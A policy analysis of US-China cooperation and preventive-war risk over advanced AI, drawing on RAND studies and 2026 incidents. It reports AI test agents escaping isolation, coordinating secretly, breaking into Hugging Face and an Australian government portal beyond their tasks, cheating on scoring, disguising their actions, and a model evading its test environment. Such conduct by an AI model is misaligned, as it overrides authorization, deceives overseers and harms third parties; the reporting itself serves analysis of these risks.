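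Helping a rival control its AI is more worrying when the rival is holding back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when two competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Help that also improved the rival's technology could therefore end its restraint. If the rival is behind and cautious, it might be better to share incident reports and evidence of danger than techniques that bring it closer to the lead.

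### Whether the rival would trust the help

B has to believe the help is what it appears to be. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001. Washington decided not to share its warhead locks, and Pakistani officials suspected that American technology inside their weapons might contain a hidden "kill switch".

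Chinese and American engineers could have the same suspicion about each other's monitoring software. Bucknall and colleagues consider this danger in tools for checking compliance with an agreement, because a rival might insert a back door that lets it cheat. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. That should work for monitoring software too, though criminals and escaped AI systems could also study the published code.

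B might also suspect that A's advice is meant to slow it down. States and companies have often used international standards to favour their own industries, so a proposal for six months of extra testing could look like a competitor's trick. A would be more convincing if it followed the same rules itself, as it would under a ban.

It is not obvious which country should teach the other, since laboratories in each have made mistakes that the other could learn from. An exchange of lessons would also be easier to accept than an offer of help, because neither government would have to admit that its engineers were less competent.

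Even if B accepts the help, A may not be able to tell whether B is using it, and would then remain afraid. This verification problem limits every proposal so far, but it matters more here because the purpose of the help is to make A less afraid.

### What no country can yet teach

The more basic objection is that no known technique would keep a superintelligence under control. Bucknall and colleagues say that current safety methods offer limited guarantees and may not work for systems that act more independently or fail in new ways. They also say that methods for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification are severely underdeveloped, and inadequate for language models or complex agents.

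If all ten points of B's risk came from problems that nobody has solved, A could not remove any of that risk by sharing what it knows. A would also be wrong to blame its fear on B's incompetence, since A's own engineers could not solve those problems either. The case for help is therefore stronger for the AI systems of the next few years than for superintelligence. For example, good containment, which required no theoretical breakthrough, might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

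Sharing evidence of failure could still be valuable. Suppose A discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. B may think A is exaggerating if A only announces this, but if A hands over the test that revealed the problem, B's engineers can run it on their own models without having to trust A. This may be the best argument for sharing test methods, because it addresses the disagreement about danger that leads B to take the risk.

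A test could also miss a real problem, perhaps because the AI system detects that it is being tested, and wrongly reassure both governments. If both used the same flawed test, they would make the same mistake, so each has a reason to keep developing its own tests.

### The American-Chinese arrangement of 2026

The United States and China have begun to try a cautious version of this approach. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, since the United States sent technical experts and China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised discussion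 of risk. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A new US-China dialogue on AI safety was one of the main results of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Before they began, Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warned that competition might overshadow the effort to manage shared risks. It also said the Hugging Face break-in had made regular communication more important.

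Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that on 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House fact sheet also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The next meeting was due by November. The two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue need not be about AI far beyond human ability.

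In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is mostly the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier, as long as it concerns general procedures. Sharing tests for cyberattack skills would fall in the area they consider harder. Bessent's plan did not include sharing training methods.

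The incident channel remained vague. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would disclose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war, and to try to make the weapon harmless.

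An AI incident is harder to define than a possible detonation, and a government may not know that an incident has happened. OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, so even a well-staffed channel could not have carried an early warning. The American government would also depend on companies to report their failures promptly.

A government must also be willing to use the channel to report a loss of control. If Washington expected Beijing to respond to a report with sabotage, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet and hope to fix the problem alone. Threats to punish a loss of control therefore discourage reporting. The channel would work better if both sides promised to treat an early report as a request for help.

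Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control the technology. Bessent reported a more definite agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could prevent some battlefield accidents, but it would not help a laboratory contain a model during testing.

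Neither account of the Shenzhen summit mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. Both do show the United States and China competing even as they cooperate. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

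Turning the arrangement into practical help would require people who can do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that approval from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. It adds that this is harder for the United States, where many senior officials leave whenever the administration changes. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two countries use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. They could start modestly by agreeing on what counts as an incident, which would give them something to report through the new channel.

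## The case that states will not attack over this fear and should not plan to

Threats, bans and offers of help all start from the idea that a government might act on its fear of a rival's AI. Several specialists in international security doubt that it would attack a nuclear power, and some think that preparing to attack would make matters worse. These are separate claims, because a government that will probably never attack may still gain from thinking the question through, and a warning against planning attacks matters most if attacks are likely.

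### When the pressure to attack is greatest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers three scenarios for a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same conclusion.

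According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, the odds of attack in the revised version depend on four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, the losses they would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead.

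This framework suits the power motive better than the control motive. An escaped AI system does not strengthen the country that built it, and it can harm countries that never expected to fight that country. A government that fears an accident still has to consider whether an attack would work and what it would lose by attacking.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes the country that already has AGI the more likely attacker, whereas arguments about deterrence usually use the example of China sabotaging an American project. One plausible reason is that the leading country would be attacking a weaker opponent and would have seen firsthand what AGI can do. Its leaders might also readily believe that a rival rushing to catch up will lose control of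 AI that their own engineers have mastered. Fear of an accident would then give them a reason, or a pretext, for an attack that would also keep them ahead.

Delaney is less reassured and sees a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems, which are again about power.

### Three reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

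Under the earlier test, state A gains by attacking if *sq* > *w*, and each reason affects one of these terms. Disbelief lowers *q*, the risk A sees in the rival's project. Doubts about feasibility lower *s*, the share of that risk an attack would remove. Nuclear weapons raise *w*, the added chance of a ruinous war.

Disbelief is the least durable of the three. Suppose A's leaders put the risk at 0.1% and think an attack would halve it. They should accept no more than 0.05 percentage points of added war risk, which rules out almost any attack. If a frightening incident raised their estimate to 20%, they would accept up to 10 percentage points.

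Governments have changed their priorities quickly before. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that George W. Bush's administration planned to reduce America's global commitments until the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew the United States back in, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. A serious AI accident could similarly change the priorities of leaders who had ignored years of warnings.

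Rendall and colleagues themselves think a visible intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds, and they cite the Cuban missile crisis as proof that a state will sometimes risk nuclear war. But that might happen very late. They argue that people could stop an AI bent on thwarting them only before it became superintelligent. Leaders who waited for an intelligence explosion to convince them would have little time to investigate, negotiate or choose a limited response.

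Nuclear weapons would still restrain leaders who were convinced the danger was real. If an attack would cut the risk from a rival's AI from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of a ruinous war by 15 percentage points, even frightened leaders should hold back. Covert sabotage adds less risk of war, so the case for expecting restraint is much stronger for missile strikes than for computer worms. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might try cyberattacks, but think it unclear whether these would work.

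War could also begin over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Neither government would then have to decide that fear of an AI accident was reason enough to fight, because that fear would add to several existing reasons for conflict.

### What leaders would have to believe

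Rendall and colleagues observe that complacency may lower the risk of preventive war while leading states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. Import AI warns that government advisers may raise the odds of an attack if they convince leaders that AI will change the world, but will leave leaders unprepared if they say little.

The pressure to race or attack is weaker than it looks, because it depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence. If they think it will be decisive and easy to control, they have a reason to race. If they think they can control it and their rival cannot, they have a reason to attack. If they think nobody can control it, their first step should be to stop their own project. Advisers who talk only about how powerful AI will be are therefore more likely to encourage conflict than those who also explain how little anyone knows about controlling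 it.

### What nuclear weapons would still deter

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains differing views on how much the prospect of AGI should alarm governments. Fearon, whose theory explains why states sometimes fight preventive wars, wrote the most reassuring chapter.

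Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy a well-prepared opponent's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, without being able to test the operation first. The defender could add decoys, cut its launch systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon therefore sees no military advantage in being first to AGI that would justify panic or very dangerous policies.

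Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered the spread of drones with jammers and nets. Even a perfect planner would sometimes lose to an enemy that made itself unpredictable. Weisiger concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about how soon it will transform war.

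These are good reasons to worry less about a rival's power. In the sum from the beginning, *pL* + (1 − *p*)*D*, they lower *D*, the harm from a rival that keeps control of its AI, but not *pL*, the expected harm from an escape. Fearon acknowledges this limit. Of five security problems that RAND researchers have identified, Fearon considers two, decisive new weapons and a shift in global power, too unlikely to warrant pre-emptive attacks. Fearon reports having no considered view on a third, the emergence of artificial entities that threaten global security with "their own agency".

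Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, because today's systems combine impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning. Such a system would be less likely to win a war outright, but it would be no easier to control.

Nuclear deterrence also leaves more room for attack than the North Korean example suggests. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. The outcome depends partly on how much each side cares. A government that thought its survival was at stake might accept very high risks against a rival that thought only a research programme was at stake. But the rival would accept more risk once missiles were falling on its territory, so restraint is still more likely, though not guaranteed.

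Fearon warns against imagining AI with unlimited powers. If AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with the result. Fearon intends this as a reason to limit speculation, but the argument closely resembles the case for a universal ban.

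Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They argue that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They are right that being unable to imagine a danger is poor evidence of safety. But this argument does not show that the risk is high enough to justify an attack, and they don't recommend one.

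### Whether a faster race would be calmer

Brundage takes the prospect of attack more seriously than Fearon does. Stable nuclear deterrence took years of strategic thinking, diplomacy and contact between armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. If a state believed that a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, the pressure to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state had incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, though it would often be preventive.

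Brundage and Fearon could both be right, because Fearon mostly discusses what AI could do, while Brundage discusses what frightened leaders might believe. Mueller makes the same distinction in another chapter, stressing that stability depends on leaders' beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. A country could attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

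Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. A quick and fairly open race would shorten that period. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments foresee the consequences of their actions in a crisis and so misread each other less often.

This might calm a state that fears its rival's power, but it could well alarm one that fears an accident. Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. A faster race would shorten the period of guesswork, but it would also leave less time to make AI safe. Greater openness would calm outsiders only if what they saw was reassuring.

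In the same volume, Vaynman and Volpe propose managing the tension through a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This would help a state worried about new weapons. It would help less with accidents, because civilian systems can escape too, although the cartel might include safety protocols in its standards.

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three categories: protecting the projects, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. The first two might prevent an attack without reducing the fear of an accident. Only reassurance addresses that fear, provided it includes evidence that the AI is under control.

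### Why planning an attack could backfire

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that a long standoff could make misaligned AI more likely. Threats could also raise that risk in other ways. Rendall and colleagues say that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. A laboratory that expected sabotage would have similar reasons to hide its work and turn away foreign experts, including those who might have spotted a dangerous mistake.

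Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to a catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of social systems, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. An attack on a rival's project would reduce the danger of takeover but risk a preventive war. The reduction might not last, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these dangers can arise at many stages, including long after the first AGI is built. They do not reject all threats, though, and *Against racing to AGI* includes "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to a race.

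Katzke and Futerman argue more broadly in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons against it. A government races because it believes superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. If it is right, its rivals have a reason to attack before the project succeeds. An AI system able to defeat a great power might also be able to escape its makers' control. Whoever controlled it at home might no longer have to answer to voters or courts. If superintelligence would not be decisive, a government could tolerate coming second and would have much less need to race.

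*Against racing to AGI* presents the view that favours racing as a table of payoffs for two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Only the order of these numbers matters in the paper. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the numbers are treated as real values and racing carries a 30% chance of a disaster worth 0, the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.8. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Visible preparations for an attack are likely to destroy the trust that mutual restraint requires.

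Plans to attack could also set off the race they are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If the United States prepared to strike Chinese data centres, Beijing could reasonably infer that Washington considered superintelligence decisive.

Confidence that nobody will attack is risky too, because it can make racing look safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, seemed to assume in 2024 that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war. Governments can use a forecast of restraint when deciding whether to panic, but they should not rely on it too heavily when deciding whether to race.

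The arguments against racing are also less useful to a government whose rival is racing anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if an opponent is certain to race, though they find such certainty implausible and think a government can influence its opponent's choice. If the government fails to do so, it still has to decide how to respond.

### The danger of improvising

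If states refuse to plan, their leaders might not consider whether to attack until they are in a crisis, with poor information and little sleep. Brundage notes that governments did not set up nuclear hotlines until the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed them.

Rehearsal can reveal such gaps at little cost. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants face an AI-related national security crisis, guided by a simulated national security adviser. In one exercise, covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency", participants played the president's most senior security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. Officials who mistook an escaped Chinese system for a Chinese weapon might retaliate against a government that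 needed their help.

Governments can plan for such a crisis without planning an attack. Officials could decide in advance whom to call, what evidence to ask for, which computers they would want the other government to switch off, and how to keep their own hospitals and power stations running. Frelinger and Mueller recommend similar preparation. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

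It is harder to say whether governments should draw up attack plans too. A plan made calmly might be less reckless than an improvised one, but having it ready would also make an attack easier to order. Suppose an unprepared government has a 10% chance of attacking in a crisis, and half of such attacks lead to a ruinous war. If planning doubled the chance of an attack and halved the share that escalated, the risk of war would still be 5%. The plan would be worth having only if the extra attacks did some good, or if it reduced escalation by more than it encouraged attack. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, which is a better reason to keep such plans limited and secret than to build a public strategy around them.

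Brundage would keep force as a last resort under agreed rules. States would first define safety standards, monitor compliance, and restrict trade with violators. In extreme cases, such as a country removing human oversight from AI that does high-risk research, a coalition could threaten military action. Brundage distinguishes this from a pre-emptive war, which arises partly because no such standards exist. Of the contributors, Brundage worries most about war and also leaves the most room for planned force. Fearon thinks AGI is much less likely to upset the nuclear balance, and sees no case for pre-emptive attack on grounds of power.

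A shared fear of accidents might help states agree on such standards. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which growing risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Agreed standards would also tell a government in advance which conduct would provoke the others, and it would be harder to accuse a coalition than a single rival of seeking an advantage. But attacking a nuclear-armed violator would be about as dangerous with the standards as without them.

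## Whether governments hold this fear

Whether a state would attack because it fears that a rival's AI will escape human control depends largely on what its leaders believe. In 2026 AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without being instructed to, and officials in several countries had to respond. Their statements and actions are some of the best public evidence of whether any government has this motive.

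Officials can worry about AI for other reasons. They may fear that companies in their own country will lose control of it or that people will deliberately use it to do harm (*misuse*), or they may have the power motive. A statement shows the control motive only if it expresses both fear of an accident by a foreign developer and a wish to stop that developer's project.

### What happened in 2026, and to whom

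The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation had worked out how to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

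Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in, so probably no one stopped the attack on purpose. The agents also disguised their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

The inquiry had limits that a suspicious foreign government would notice. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free access to AI models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential material from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

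The victim was an American company, so the attack harmed no other state. Anthropic has had similar failures. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that both companies disclosed cases in which their software broke into other companies' networks during routine testing, and links to a Reuters report from 9 September on Anthropic's fourth such incident. Biddle does not describe any foreign government as a victim of Anthropic's software.

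ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that on 18 July an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* puts the breach in June and adds that the agent reached data that was not public. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing a department's general address. Even if the breach happened in July, Australia did not know about it for nearly eight weeks.

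Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach and the delay. Australia closed the portal and moved the data. It also planned an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had missed the intrusion. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was not particularly sensitive and compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence. He said the government was concerned because the agent "wasn't asked to" do this.

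Marles described a fear of foreign AI that its makers did not control. Australia is an American ally, and in the remarks ABC News reports, neither he nor Albanese accused Washington of hostility or worried about its power. Their response also fell far short of preventive action. They complained to a company and considered prosecuting it, but they did not threaten its country or demand that it stop developing AI. They might react more strongly to a breach that shut down a hospital.

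Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian breach raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI causing hostile acts without a political decision. The victim of such an act could blame a government that did not order it. Australia could not have made this mistake because it learned of the breach from OpenAI.

The main Chinese example is Kimi K3. According to The Straits Times, the British test environment it bypassed belonged to the government's AI Security Institute. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) credits what appears to be the same finding to the US-based Frontier Security, and says the model exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing. Neither source mentions damage outside the test or a British protest to Beijing, so Kimi K3 gave foreign governments much less to complain about than OpenAI's agents did.

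### China's warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about this danger well before the break-ins. In September 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversaw a safety framework that explicitly included a loss-of-control scenario. The Straits Times reports that the framework did not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to human survival.

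A third version appeared on 14 September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new version focuses on autonomous agents and AI in physical machines, and identifies loss of control as a core risk. According to Thorbecke, the version also describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. This comes close to describing an intelligence explosion.

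China first published the scenario almost two years before the break-in, so it could not have invented the concern to embarrass OpenAI. But the frameworks are guidance rather than law, and they cover AI in general. They are good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but do little to show that those officials fear American laboratories in particular.

Xi Jinping has spoken in similar terms, saying in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". At the White House on 24 September he said "we have both the capability and responsibility" to keep it there, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). That remark expresses confidence and accuses nobody. Thorbecke connects Xi's position to his interest in maintaining order. An uncontrollable Chinese AI system would threaten that order at least as directly as an American one.

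China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's intelligence services and secret police, came closer to describing fear of a rival's AI. In a notice of 5 August, it said an OpenAI model had lost control and escaped (国家安全部 2026, in Chinese). It warned that the consequences would be unthinkable if such risks spread to government, finance or energy. It blamed closed AI models, calling them "black boxes" whose users cannot see what the models are doing, and pointed out that investigators had needed a Chinese open model to trace the attack.

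This explanation doesn't fit the incident very well. The agents were running inside OpenAI, whose engineers had far better access to them than any customer would, and the attack still happened. The explanation does suit Chinese developers, many of whom release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. But experts cited by The Straits Times warn that people can modify and redistribute these models with little oversight, and a developer cannot switch off copies that other people are running.

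In the full notice, which appears in 华龙网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), the ministry advises readers to avoid foreign AI tools of unclear origin, protect their bank card numbers and keep state secrets away from any online AI. It makes no demands of OpenAI or the American government. The notice shows fear of a rival's accident but no wish to stop the rival's project. This is weak evidence about what the ministry may be planning, because an intelligence ministry would be unlikely to announce plans for sabotage in a public notice.

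Wang Lihong, a cybersecurity official at the internet regulator, went a little further on 1 September. 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that several technology giants had recently reported models going out of control, including agents that attacked real systems outside a test. Wang called for high vigilance against "extreme" loss of control. The companies were unnamed, but the description fits the American incidents.

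Wang also listed "technological hegemony" among the dangers, accusing certain countries of using export controls to create supply-chain barriers and of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. Wang did not say which reports, though the Kimi K3 finding had appeared only weeks earlier. If Chinese officials regard foreign tests as smears, American warnings about the safety of Chinese AI are unlikely to persuade them.

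### Misuse or escape in Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the internet regulator's journal that named two American AI models as risks to China. The six dangers he lists, summarised in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), suggest that the article is not evidence that the Chinese government fears a rival's AI escaping human control, although Reuters covered it in a report on that subject.

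| Danger on Chen's list | What Chen describes | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spreading AI-made rumours and propaganda | Misuse |
| Cyberattack | Models that make it faster and cheaper to find flaws and exploit them | Misuse and a rival's power |
| Espionage | Foreign agencies using AI to collect data, and users leaking it | Misuse |
| Technology monopoly | Other countries restricting chips and closing off their models | A rival's power |
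| Social governance | Bias, abuse of personal data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | AI in general |
| Warfare | AI that gives one side the advantage on the battlefield | A rival's power |

Chen mentions the two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks. He says some countries and organisations can now find weaknesses quickly, link them into an attack and complete complex hacking tasks. Martin notes that Chen does not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. Chen also describes fully automated attacks and a contest of "AI versus AI", but he still means attacks that countries and organisations choose to launch.

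Only the social governance entry is mainly about unintended harm, and even there Chen writes about opaque algorithms and unreliable data rather than AI that resists its operators. Chen opens the article with international competition, calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen's main fears are therefore misuse and American power.

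The minister left escape off the list even though the ministry had issued a notice about it less than six weeks earlier. The omission may reflect a division of labour, since the internet regulator published its new framework on loss of control the next day, and an intelligence ministry's job is to look for enemies. The ministry may also regard an escaped AI as a useful story for warning the public about foreign software, but not as one of the main threats to the state.

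### Why Beijing distrusts calls to slow down

Some of the most alarming warnings come from inside American companies. Biddle reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Anthropic has called for slower development, which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times denounced as a "Cold War" tactic. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

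The suspicion is understandable, because a freeze would preserve the American lead and Washington is already restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chen Yixin complains that some countries impose such restrictions in the name of "national security". Chinese officials can believe that AI might escape human control and still doubt the motives of Americans who warn them about it.

These doubts can matter a great deal, because a warning is far less persuasive when the person giving it stands to gain. Suppose an official in Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that Americans would call for a slowdown with 90% probability if it were serious, and with 60% probability if it were not, because a slowdown would protect their lead. Hearing the call should then raise the official's estimate only from 50% to 60%. If Americans would make the call only 10%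 of the time without a serious danger, the estimate should rise to 90%.

Some people in the Chinese industry explain the lack of alarm differently. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, while acknowledging the need for balance.

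If Xu is right, the United States has less reason to fear a Chinese accident today than China has to fear an American one. But on the earlier estimate of a six-month gap, Chinese laboratories would soon reach the abilities that caused trouble in America. They may also be closer than they look. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress towards AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

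There is already some evidence against Xu's claim. Kimi K3 got around its restrictions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek warns in a paper co-written by its chief executive that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Neither suggests an imminent catastrophe, but both concern the kind of behaviour that worries American researchers. Speeding up to experience the danger would be an odd way to prepare for it, particularly when Chinese laboratories could study the American failures instead.

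### What American officials have said

Donald Trump has mostly discussed AI as a contest with China. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and says he favours unfettered development to preserve the American advantage. Xi's remarks about human control gave Trump a chance to ask for limits on Chinese laboratories, but Beijing would have expected similar limits on American ones. If Trump had mainly feared a Chinese accident, he might have considered such an exchange worthwhile.

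Bessent's later remark that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is more ambiguous. A lead helps if the danger is that the Chinese government or a criminal will use those models, since better AI could block their attacks. It might also help contain a weak Chinese system that escaped, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control in the first place. The remark therefore fits fear of misuse or Chinese power better than fear of an accident.

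Members of Congress have talked more about escape, but mostly in connection with American companies, as Sanders and Casar did when they proposed their ban. Biddle mentions another proposal, from the House of Representatives in July, that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

In June, American intelligence agencies and their Five Eyes partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned publicly that advanced AI models could transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. Martin compares this warning to Chen Yixin's concern about hacking, so it too is mainly about what people will do with AI. Classified assessments and military plans may treat the risk of China losing control of an AI quite differently. They would matter more than speeches, because the officials who write them would also help to plan any sabotage.

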